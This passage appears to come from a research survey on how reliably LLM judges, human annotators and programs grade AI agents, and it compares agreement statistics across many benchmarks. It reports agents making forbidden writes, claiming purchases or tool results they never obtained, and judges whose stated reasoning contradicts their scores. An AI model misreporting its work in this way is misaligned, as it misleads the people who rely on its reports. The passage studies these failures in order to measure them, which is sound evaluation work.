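| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 0.15 | 85% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 0.15 | 86% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 0.46 | 57% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0.23 | 15% | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 76.6% | 0.50 | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's program | 81.8% | 0.63 | 53% | 0 | 9 |

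GPT-4.1 was hardly better than its smaller version. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy was clearly better, though it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. Its reported pass rate was almost exactly right only because its false passes (13.1% of episodes) and false fails (13.2%) cancelled out. Its agreement with the people was 2.9 points below the boundary check's, with a 95% confidence interval from 14 points below to 8 above. This interval is too wide to show that either is better or that they are equally good.

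With the policy in its prompt, the same model caught every forbidden write but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the human annotators considered correct in all three respects. Some of these rejections may reflect a different standard rather than misreading. The annotators had agreed to call an episode compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. A judge that applies the policy to every step will reject many more episodes, because even those with perfect scores often contain the procedural breaches that *Willful Disobedience* found. The model's pass rate for the same episodes would have been 57% without the policy in its prompt and 15% with it.

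The study has several limits. The agents and the main judge date from April 2025, and newer agents may make subtler mistakes. All the judges came from OpenAI and used variants of one prompt. The two annotators were Im and a colleague, although Im has published their original labels. Eleven forbidden writes are too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

The comparison with the boundary check is also uneven, because the check receives one bit of gold information per task and the judge receives none. Im suggests that a live service could supply this bit by specifying which types of request should lead to a change. That would work for baggage questions, which should never lead to a change, but not for cancellation requests, which produced the forbidden writes, because the right answer there depends on the ticket.

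### Benchmarks that report high agreement

Several 2026 benchmarks report much better agreement between judges and people, with kappas from about 0.84 to 0.94.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested phone agents on incomplete requests, such as booking "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agent has to infer the restaurant from the user's history and ask for the time and the number of guests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received pass-or-fail criteria for each task, along with a profile of the user and other details hidden from the agent. On 100 episodes, it agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of whole-task verdicts (kappa 0.94).

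In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) turned the gold answers of the benchmarks τ²-bench and ToolSandbox into grading notes, which are short statements of what the agent should do, such as "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N." GPT-4.1 judged each note separately, several times, and the majority verdict counted. When the agent was GPT-5, GPT-4.1's kappa with a human rater was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.92 on ToolSandbox. Across the four agents they checked, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94.

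In Do and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether a coding agent had read all the files it needed and no others. The judge received a list of those files and reached a kappa of 0.85 against the majority view of three annotators.

All these judges had something that Im's judges lacked: a statement of what a correct episode contains.

| Study | Judge | What the judge had to go on | Kappa with people |
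|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Criteria, user profile, hidden details | 0.89 per criterion, 0.94 per task |
| Chong and colleagues, airline tasks | GPT-4.1 | One grading note at a time | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| Do and colleagues, files read | Gemini 3 Flash | List of required files | 0.85 |
| Do and colleagues, instructions followed | Gemini 3 Flash | Task and its requirements | 0.37 |
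| Im, task correctness | GPT-4.1 | Conversation and customer's instructions | 0.15 |
| Im, task correctness | GPT-4.1 | The same, plus the policy | 0.15 |

The most informative comparison is between Chong and colleagues' results and Im's, because GPT-4.1 judged τ²-bench airline episodes in both. Its kappa was at least 0.71 with grading notes and about 0.15 without them. The comparison is not controlled, since Im's sample included retail tasks, the studies used different episodes, and judging one note is easier than judging a whole episode. Still, the gap is large, and the judge's capability cannot explain it. Im also cites *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which found that judges' alignment fell 1.5 times faster when they had no gold answer.

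The policy did not help GPT-4.1 in the same way, probably because a judge with only the policy still has to work out how it applies to this customer. A note that names the reservation to cancel already contains that result.

A reference answer does not guarantee good grading either. When Do and colleagues gave the list of required files to two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each agreed with the annotators on 85% of episodes, but their kappas were 0.08 and −0.01.

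### What high agreement leaves out

The figures from Chong and colleagues come from very small samples, between 27 and 42 notes per agent and benchmark. When the human rater marked a case as ambiguous, the researchers counted it as agreement. For ToolSandbox, they also kept only the events that must happen, so an agent could satisfy every note and still make a forbidden change. They also acknowledge that a judge that reads only the trace cannot tell whether the database really changed.

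Agreement between annotators and a judge also does not show that their criteria are right. In iPrefBench both applied the same list, so a mistake in the list would lead both to the same wrong verdict and leave kappa unchanged. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 842 professional tasks, and an LLM judge grades each one against criteria for the finished work and the steps taken. To audit the benchmark, two experts rated a sample of the tasks and criteria, giving an average of about 4.5 out of 5. These ratings support the criteria but do not show that the judge applies them accurately.

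Small errors in applying the criteria can matter, because the benchmark's strict score passes a task only if the agent meets every one. Claude Opus 4.8 met 85.7% of the criteria for finished work, but met all of them on only 40.9% of tasks. The audited tasks have about eight such criteria each, so a judge that wrongly rejected 2% of satisfied criteria, with independent errors, would fail about 15% of the tasks where the agent had met them all.

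High raw agreement can be uninformative when violations are rare. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with Do and colleagues' annotators on 92.5% of 200 episodes about whether the agent had made needless changes to its computing environment, and on 93.5% about whether it had wasted computing resources, but the kappas were −0.01 and −0.02. Do and colleagues attribute these low kappas to the rarity of violations. Rarity does explain the high raw agreement, but with violations this rare, kappa can be negative at those levels of agreement only if the judge and the annotators never flagged the same episode. The benchmark nevertheless relies on this judge for its figures on both violations, including needless environment changes in 53% of one agent's runs on one group of tasks.

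On these results, the third premise is well supported when someone has already worked out what a correct episode contains, but that is much of the work the judge was supposed to save. The judge is still useful for its flexibility with wording, though for actions such as a cancellation, a program could often check the same note.

### Biases and stress tests

Judges' documented biases include *position bias*, favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt (for example, first); *length bias*, preferring the longer of two equally good answers; and *self-preference*, favouring text from the judge's own model or model family. In a large evaluation by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), cited by Im, judges' agreement with their own earlier verdicts exceeded 0.95, but their verdicts were still systematically biased.

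Position bias matters most when a judge compares two answers, so evaluators who grade one episode at a time largely avoid it. Problems with length are harder to avoid because agents' traces are long. Do and colleagues read their judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements with people occurred in runs with exceptionally long logs. They suspect that the judges lose track of what has accumulated in the log, which is a different problem from a preference for long answers.

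The evidence that judges favour agents running on their own model is suggestive at best. In Chong and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 agreed least with the human rater when the agent was also GPT-4.1, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.60, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for the other three agents. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but so could chance. The lowest kappa is based on 40 notes, and if the agent had achieved nine in ten of them, about three disagreements would bring kappa down to 0.60. One result from Do and colleagues points the other way. A Gemini judge assigned a 53% rate of needless environment changes to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 16.5% to GPT-5 in the same software and on the same tasks. Gemini may simply have behaved worse, but the judge still recorded the difference.

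Stress tests check for such weaknesses by changing the material in a known way and seeing whether the verdict changes only when it should. Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, built a tool that either rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict flips, or changes only its layout, wording or length so that the verdict should stay the same. They used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges, and none was reliable throughout. On two of the three text benchmarks, the judges did worst when only blank lines, spaces or indentation had changed. When grading student essays from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of the paraphrased ones.

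For agents, the tool edits the trace. One model plans changes to particular messages, and another makes them, so that an acceptable episode breaks a rule or an unacceptable one meets the criteria. Dev and colleagues applied this to 16 episodes from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet 4.5:

| Judge | Correct on traces edited to break a rule | Correct on traces edited to meet the criteria |
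|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 tended to miss violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to flag violations that were no longer there. With 16 episodes, a difference of three verdicts could easily be chance, so the table is a poor guide to which judge to choose. It is better evidence that judges with similar overall accuracy can err in opposite directions. The method also takes more human work than it may seem to. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 traces edited to break a rule, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered.

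### What a closed model adds

Models whose weights anyone can download share most of these faults. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, did no better with the list of required files than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another, Llama 4 Maverick, matched GPT-4o on the edited traces. But a judge available only through a company's interface brings two further problems.

Researchers who use a proprietary model as a judge cannot investigate why it reached a verdict. Judges usually write out their reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Dev and colleagues dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the AgentHarm test because its written reasoning frequently contradicted the score it returned. They would not have noticed a plausible explanation that agreed with the score but had nothing to do with how the model reached it. If researchers had the model's weights, they could examine its internal activity or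 alter it and observe the effect, although current methods would give only a partial answer. Without the weights, they can only vary the prompt and compare verdicts, as Im did with the policy. They may not control basic settings either. GPT-5.6 Sol does not let users set its temperature, which governs how random its output is, and Im left its reasoning effort at the company's default. The company can also withdraw the model, after which nobody can repeat the grading.

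The other problem is that the same company often makes both the judge and the agent. OpenAI models played the agent, the customer and the judge in Im's study. In iPrefBench, Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the simulated user and one of the seven agents under test, and the two highest success rates went to Claude models. This overlap can distort results even without deliberate favouritism. Models from one company probably share training data and methods, so a judge may misread a policy in the same way as the agent and approve the mistake.

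Ning and colleagues dealt with this partly by repeating the grading with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which gave consistent results, and by comparing their judge's verdicts with people's. Using a second company's judge helps detect bias towards one company's models, but it is less useful for finding mistakes that most current models share. Finding those requires verdicts that do not come from a language model.

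## Human labels: cost, agreement and error

People can judge episodes in place of a language model, but the cost grows quickly when the aim is to measure reliability, and people often disagree about what happened.

### The labelling bill

Measuring accuracy takes one run of each task, but measuring reliability takes several runs under several conditions. The number of runs and the number of conditions each multiply the number of episodes to grade.

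A study about the size of Rabanser and colleagues' work on GAIA would have 165 tasks, five runs of each and 15 models. If every model did all five runs under each of four conditions (normal, failing tools, reformatted data and reworded instructions), there would be 165 × 5 × 4 × 15 = 49,500 episodes. At ten minutes each, labelling them would take one person 8,250 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Labelling a single run of all 165 tasks for one model under one condition would take 27.5 hours.

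Ten minutes is probably too low. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026), three professional annotators took about 20 minutes per episode to review agents' work on τ-bench's retail tasks and 30 minutes on data-analysis coding. They only had to check errors that LLM judges had already flagged. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, *Counsel* cites about two hours per episode from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal et al., 2025). The four experts in *TRAIL* marked 841 separate errors in 148 traces, which is much more work than giving a pass or fail.

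*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-documented figures on how long pass-or-fail labelling takes. The team collected 1,019 episodes of computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Three annotators labelled each episode, and two senior reviewers decided cases where the three disagreed. The labelling and review took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes per episode.

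| Basis for the estimate | Time per episode | Hours for 49,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the illustration | 10 minutes | 8,250 |
| Pisupati and colleagues, retail tasks | 20 minutes | 16,500 |
| Pisupati and colleagues, data analysis | 30 minutes | 24,750 |
| Sun and colleagues, three annotators and review | 47 minutes | about 38,900 |
| SWE-bench, every error marked | 2 hours | 99,000 |

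At the $50 an hour that Do and colleagues paid, 16,500 hours of labelling would cost $825,000. Using the most capable judge in Im's study would cost about $1,400 for the same number of verdicts. Each new model also adds to the human labelling cost, because it produces new episodes. In this illustration, one more model means 3,300 more episodes and, at 20 minutes each, 1,100 more hours. Evaluators can reduce the cost by labelling only a sample, but this introduces some uncertainty.

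### Letting a model go first

Some researchers save time by having a language model draft the labels. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent episodes with more than 63,000 steps in total, which would have been too expensive to annotate by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people reviewed each failed episode and settled every label. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. These figures may be somewhat inflated, since two people correcting the same draft can agree because both missed the same mistake.

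Pisupati and colleagues first had open-weight judges flag errors, and human annotators then reviewed only the episodes with at least one flag. The annotators rejected 287 of the 1,131 flagged errors, or about a quarter. Because they did not review the other episodes, the labels don't measure how many errors the judges missed, and missed errors matter at least as much for reliability as false alarms.

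Training a judge takes even more labels than testing one. Sun and colleagues wanted about 100,000 labelled episodes to train open-weight judges, which would have taken people nearly 80,000 hours at the study's labelling rate. Instead, they kept episodes on which a panel of strong models agreed almost unanimously. The larger of the resulting judges reached 85.6% accuracy on the human-labelled episodes, about four percentage points below the best proprietary model. This method removes disagreements but not mistakes shared by the whole panel, and they found that strong judges tend to fail on the same episodes.

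### Work that comes before grading

Automated grading still requires people to write the tasks and the gold answers or criteria. For *OSReward*, annotators explored the software and wrote about 1,500 task instructions, of which about 800 passed other annotators' screening for ambiguity. The 800 hours of labelling do not include this work.

A gold answer can be used to score every episode of its task, while a human label covers only one episode. In the illustration, each task produces 300 episodes, which take 100 hours to label at 20 minutes each. Writing and checking a gold answer therefore saves time if it takes less than 100 hours. Few answers take nearly that long, so for tasks with a checkable result, a gold answer takes much less time than labelling.

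That advantage depends on the gold answer being right. A mistake in it can make all 300 verdicts wrong, whereas a person who mislabels an episode gets only that verdict wrong. The known faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks suggest that benchmark designers have put too little effort into checking. A mistake in a judge's written criteria can likewise affect every verdict based on them.

### What expert labels revealed about other graders

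Expert labels are particularly useful for finding the errors that cheaper graders make. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 episodes of web agents carrying out tasks in a browser. The episodes came from four models and 351 tasks in five existing benchmarks. Six experts on web agents judged whether each episode succeeded, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. The study then compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and of the benchmarks' own rule-based programs.

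They report two measures:

- *Precision* is the share of episodes passed by the grader that the experts also passed. It falls when the grader gives false passes.
- *Recall* is the share of episodes passed by the experts that the grader also passed. It falls when the grader gives false fails.

No LLM judge reached 70% precision, so at least three in ten of every judge's passes were false. The most precise, based on GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The rule-based programs had higher precision (83.8%) but only 55.9% recall.

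Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the reported success rate to the true one, because both measures have the same numerator. For the GPT-4o judge the ratio is 1.19, and for the programs it is 0.67. The judge therefore overstated success by about a fifth and the programs understated it by a third. The errors also varied between agents:

| Agent | Success rate by experts | By the GPT-4o judge | By rule-based programs |
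|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but the programs that produce the benchmarks' official scores rated it three points lower. Anyone who used the official scores to choose between the two would have picked the agent the experts found weaker.

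Many of the programs' false fails came from strict text matching. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the program accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejects a full sentence that names the same park. Not all programs have this problem. On WorkArena, a set of 18 basic tasks on a business platform, the programs had a precision of 100% and a recall of 91.9%.

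The judges' false passes often came from accepting the agent's claims. In one episode, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but stopped before buying it, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

Judges did even worse on side effects. The GPT-4o judge caught 92% of the episodes in which the experts saw a risk of side effects, but its precision was below 8%, and the best precision of any judge was about 14%. Such low precision is a problem for safety measures such as compliance, which depend on finding rare violations.

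Newer judges are better than the older ones in this study. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges on their human-labelled episodes. GPT-4o accepted 31% of the failed episodes as successes, while Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, accepted 11%. The strongest judges still made about two false passes for every false fail, compared with three to one across all judges. Judges also still relied mainly on the agent's written account. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judge received made almost no difference.

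### How often people agree

In *AgentRewardBench*, a second expert annotator labelled GPT-4o's episodes on one of the five benchmarks and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases. If the annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong about 6% of the time, and even a perfect judge would appear to have a precision of about 94%. Labelling errors on that scale cannot explain precisions below 70%, but they make a difference of one or two points between judges meaningless.

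Other recent studies found similar agreement on whether an agent succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine annotators labelled 931 episodes of phone agents, with two to four people on each, and agreed in 88.4% of pairs. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had second annotators label 30% of the episodes of three computer-use agents:

| Agent | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
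|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 | 81% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 | 53% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 | 90% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. The annotators agreed most often on OpenCUA-72B, but kappa was slightly higher for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where the verdicts were more evenly split.

People agree much less on where an episode went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 trained annotators read failed episodes and marked the step that caused the failure. Their choices matched exactly in 40.3% of pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Agreement on policy compliance was also low in Im's study. High agreement on success therefore does not show that a benchmark's annotators agree on causes or violations.

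### Choosing an agreement statistic

Cohen's kappa is designed for two graders who both label every episode. Large labelling projects rarely work that way, since the people on a team take turns or three judges grade each episode. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, sets out which statistic fits which design:

| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two graders label every episode, with unordered labels such as pass and fail | Cohen's kappa |
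| A fixed number of graders, three or more, label each episode with unordered labels; the individuals may change | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some labels are missing, or the number of graders varies between episodes | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Three or more graders use an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha with a distance between labels |

*Fleiss' kappa* uses the same formula as Cohen's, but *p*ₐ is the average share of pairs of graders who agree on an episode, and *p*ₑ is calculated from the pooled labels of all graders. Suppose three people label ten episodes. They all pass seven, all fail one, and split two to one for passing the other two. A split episode has one agreeing pair out of three, so *p*ₐ is (8 + 2/3) / 10, or 0.87. The graders gave 25 passes and 5 fails, so *p*ₑ is (25/30)² + (5/30)², or 0.72. Fleiss' kappa is therefore 0.52.

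*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Both can weight a disagreement by its size. If two people rate the harm from an agent's mistake as 4 and 5 out of 5, alpha can count that as a much smaller disagreement than 1 and 5, while Fleiss' kappa treats the two cases alike. For pass-or-fail labels the distinction disappears, and alpha for the ten episodes is 0.54. The small difference from Fleiss' kappa comes from a correction for sample size.

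Caban is right in principle that Cohen's kappa is invalid outside the design it was made for, but for pass-or-fail labels the error is often small. If one grader passes 90% of episodes, another passes 70%, and they agree on 80%, Cohen's kappa is 0.41. Fleiss' kappa, which pools their labels, is 0.38. Reporting only the 80% agreement would mislead readers far more than choosing the wrong kappa.

No kappa helps when two graders pass everything. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that such graders agree 100% of the time but have an undefined kappa. Chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. Their perfect agreement does not show whether either could recognise a bad episode.

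### How often papers report one

Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and related topics from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 26 (47%) reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. The 26 include the papers that introduced τ-bench, τ²-bench, SWE-bench and GAIA.

Five of the 26 papers, including a survey and a guide to choosing statistics, did no labelling of their own, and leaving them out gives 21 of 50, or 42%. Several of the other 21 grade with a program, so an agreement statistic would make sense only for comparing the program's grades with people's. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of problem, so the share in the whole field could be quite different.

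Caban also makes the broader claim that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable statistic, reported it incompletely or gave none. This figure is much less certain. Three language models independently coded the same 55 papers, and the four raters, including Caban, put the rate between 60.7% and 84.4%. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.55 on this question, compared with 0.83 on the simpler question of which statistic a paper reported. Caban therefore treats the 80% as an expert estimate and bases the argument on the count of 26.

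Caban proposes minimum values of alpha for different uses:

- 0.67 for exploratory evaluation;
- 0.70 for scoring safety, bias, fairness and risk;
- 0.80 for scores that decide deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting.

The first threshold comes from Krippendorff's guidance, and Caban proposes the other two. The raters' agreement on the 80% figure is too low even for exploratory work, as Caban acknowledges. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha of about 0.78, which meets the first two thresholds but not the third. That figure comes from only 15 episodes, though, so the true value could easily be above or below 0.80. The first two thresholds differ by only 0.03, which is too little to matter in most studies, and it is odd that safety scoring needs barely more agreement than exploratory work.

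### Multiplying validities

Grading is only one stage at which an evaluation can go wrong. Caban combines three stages in one formula:

*V*total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

*V*₁ measures how well the tasks represent the ability in question, *V*₂ measures how closely simulated users match real ones, and *V*₃ measures how well the graders agree with an independent standard. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains.

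Caban calls this a heuristic and a conceptual bound, not a theorem. The bound assumes the three losses are independent and multiplies quantities on different scales, such as an agreement coefficient and a distance between sets of tasks. Errors also do not always compound in the final score, as in the example of a grader whose false passes and false fails cancel.

The formula is also hard to apply. For τ-bench's retail tasks, Caban estimates *V*₁ at 0.62 and *V*₂ at 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English. But the 0.62 comes from the airline tasks, where an agent that does nothing can pass 38%. There is no value for *V*₃ because the grader is a program that compares databases, and there is no second rater to compare it with. Caban therefore does not calculate the product for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper. The formula is more useful as a reminder to check the tasks and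 the simulated users as well as the grader.

### What agreement cannot show

High agreement among annotators shows that they apply the same criteria, but those criteria may still be a matter of choice. Sun and colleagues told annotators to fail any answer that the agent had not obtained or verified in its environment, even if it was correct. GAIA's program would pass a correct answer of this kind because it matches the stored one. Two groups of annotators, each trained on one of these rules, could have perfect agreement within each group and still give opposite verdicts on an agent that answers correctly from memory.

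Annotators can also agree with each other and be wrong about plain facts. For example, they may all believe an agent's claim to have finished a task, when replaying its tool calls would show that it hadn't. Sun and colleagues built a set of 284 hard episodes, mostly from cases on which their annotators had disagreed. Many are failures whose records look like successes, which misled some annotators at first. The best judge's accuracy fell from 89.7% on the full set to 69.7% on the hard episodes. About 70% of these are failures, so a grader that rejected everything would have done about as well. Judges are therefore weakest on many of the episodes that people also find hard, and the reference verdicts for those episodes depend on what two senior reviewers decided after discussion.

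Expert judgement is the best standard available for some qualities, such as how clearly an agent explained a refund, but sometimes even experts cannot provide a usable one. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' responses about mental health. Their alpha was −0.20, which means they disagreed more than chance would predict. Caban concludes that the researchers had not defined safety precisely enough to measure it. More labels would not have solved that problem, nor would an LLM judge, because it would have had no settled standard to match.

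## Checks run by a program

A program can look up whether a database lists a reservation as cancelled. The answer isn't open to debate, whereas experts may disagree about what makes a reply safe. Such a check needs so little compute that it can run on every episode of a large reliability study. However, it tests only the conditions its author wrote down, which may be more or less than the task requires.

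### What each kind of check compares

The airline tasks use *state comparison*. The agent works on one copy of the starting database. The grading program applies the stored correct actions to a fresh copy and passes the episode only if the two copies match. Because the comparison covers the whole database, it catches unwanted changes anywhere. It doesn't show how the agent reached the final state or what it told the customer. The stored answers must also include every acceptable result. If a customer will take any morning flight and there are two, an agent that books one will fail if only the other is listed.

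Searching the log for error messages is simpler than comparing states, but it reveals policy violations only when the tools enforce the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) distinguishes tools that enforce the policy from tools that do not. If a shop's cancellation tool checks that the order is still pending, a forbidden request produces an error and changes nothing. An airline's cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, in which case a forbidden cancellation goes through without an error but can still be caught by state comparison.

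For code, the usual check is a *unit test*, which runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that open-source developers have already fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that come with each task. One set fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other passes before and after, so it catches a fix that breaks something else. The agent's patch must pass both sets, and the agent has no access to either. Unit tests can accept a fix that is very different from the original developer's, but they don't show whether the code works on inputs that nobody thought to test.

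Some mistakes do not change a database, such as looking up the weather in Manchester when the user asked about London. *Call matching* catches these mistakes by comparing the tools and arguments in the log with the correct ones. The program has to allow for harmless differences, such as two ways of writing a date or two steps whose order does not matter. It will still fail an agent that gets the right information from a different tool, unless the designers have listed that tool as an alternative.

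An agent can make a correct tool call and still misreport the result. It can also report a result without having called the tool. A *grounding check* extracts values such as temperatures, prices and dates from the answer and looks for them in the tool results. It catches invented numbers but misses misleading explanations of correct ones.

### A validator for tool use

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, combined these checks in one program and used it to re-score 33,583 traces from 13 agents. The agents had used a simulated calendar, weather service, medical system and shop. Most of these tools compute their results from the arguments in the call, so the same call always returns the same result, and a program can work out afterwards what a correct call would have returned.

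The benchmark's stored reference answers were not much use for grading. They describe the task instead of giving its result, for example "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so a grader that relies on them cannot tell whether the reported temperature is right. Gurram's validator ignores them and has four components:

- *Tools*: the agent executed every required call, in the right order where order matters.
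- *Parameters*: the arguments of those calls were correct.
- *State*: if the task involves changing data, the agent made exactly the right changes.
- *Answer*: the answer contains every required value, and each value in it comes from the correct tool results, from the question, or from a simple calculation such as an average.

An episode is correct only if it passes every component that applies. Results from a call about the wrong city do not count as support, so an agent that reports Manchester's temperature as London's fails.

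Gurram compared the validator with two cheaper graders on the same traces. The first, a substring match, accepts an answer if its opening contains the start of the reference or if one of the reference's first few words appears. The second took the majority vote of three LLM judges that compared the answer with the reference.

| Agent | Validator | Substring match | Three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
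| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

(Each row is based on 306 traces, except that o3-mini has only 35.)

The validator and the substring match agree on which agent is better in only 12 of the 21 pairs, barely more than expected by chance. The judges agree with the validator in 16. The largest gap is for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ran no tool in 94% of these traces. It wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the surrounding software accepted the answer and ended the episode before running the call. The substring match passed many of these answers because they mentioned the right city or event.

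These results show a weakness of vague references more than of string matching in general. A substring match that looked for the correct temperature would have done much better. The 5.6% also depends on the software as much as on the model. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of traces in this set-up and in 93.5% with its standard tool-calling interface.

### Checking the validator against people

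Three annotators had labelled 100 of the traces, with close agreement (Fleiss' kappa 0.88). The validator could score 85 of these, and its scores differed from the annotators' majority label on 18. Gurram replayed the tool calls to find the correct results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two cases were ambiguous. In eight of the 18 traces, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result. In four others, it had rightly refused, for example because a calendar slot was taken, but the annotators had marked the refusal wrong because the reference implied that the event should exist.

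The comparison is unfair to the annotators, who had only the vague references to go by. They would probably have reached most of the same verdicts as the program if they had seen the replayed results. But the comparison does show how agreement can mislead. The validator's kappa with the annotators was 0.53 and a GPT-4o mini judge's was 0.54, so anyone choosing a grader by its agreement with these labels would have had no reason to prefer the validator.

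The replay is well tested, since the simulator reproduced all 10,396 tool results that Gurram checked. The adjudication is less reliable. Only one person did it, and they reviewed only the disagreements, so mistakes that the validator and the annotators shared would have gone unnoticed.

### One wrong argument

The choice of grader also changed the result of an experiment. Gurram intercepted the first tool call in an episode and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, for example changing London to Manchester. The agent then received the result for Manchester and carried on. Gurram paired each of these episodes with a normal run of the same task by the same model, giving 1,085 pairs across seven models.

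| Grader | Errors in normal runs | Change with one wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | +22.0 points |
| Three judges | 67.2% | +2.5 points |
| Substring match | 35.0% | −3.2 points |

The judges' estimate is so small mainly because they marked most answers wrong in both conditions, which left few verdicts to change. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 5.6 points, so going by their verdicts alone, the wrong argument might have had no effect.

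The validator's estimate partly follows from the experiment's design. The experiment corrupts an argument, and the validator fails any episode in which the agent never repeats the call with the correct argument. This rule accounts for 157 of the 286 tasks that were correct in the normal run and wrong in the corrupted one. However, in 135 of those 157, the answer also contained values that the correct tool results did not support, so most of the effect is real.

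Gemini 2.0 Flash had an increase of only 0.6 points. It rarely executed a tool call, so there was usually nothing to corrupt, and it was wrong about 95% of the time with or without corruption. Like Claude 3 Haiku on the airline tasks, it was a weak agent that looked robust.

Gurram also tested a safeguard that makes an agent abstain when its trace looks suspicious. The safeguard cut GPT-4o mini's wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks when scored by substring match. When scored by the validator, however, the agent without the safeguard was wrong on 70% of all tasks but only 54% of those where the safeguard made it abstain, so abstaining at random on the same number of tasks would have caught more errors.

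### When the stored answers are wrong

The benchmark also stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Gurram found that this sequence contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks (38%), a fault rate not far below that of τ-bench's airline tasks. In many cases, the program that generated the tasks had picked a product or date at random for the question and another for the answer. In others, it had ignored a condition such as "if it is in stock".

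Gurram therefore worked out the correct calls from the questions. Using the stored sequences instead would have lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. Gurram could do this because the questions came from 38 templates, and a short program for each template could extract the city, date or product. Requests that customers write in their own words would be much harder to convert into calls.

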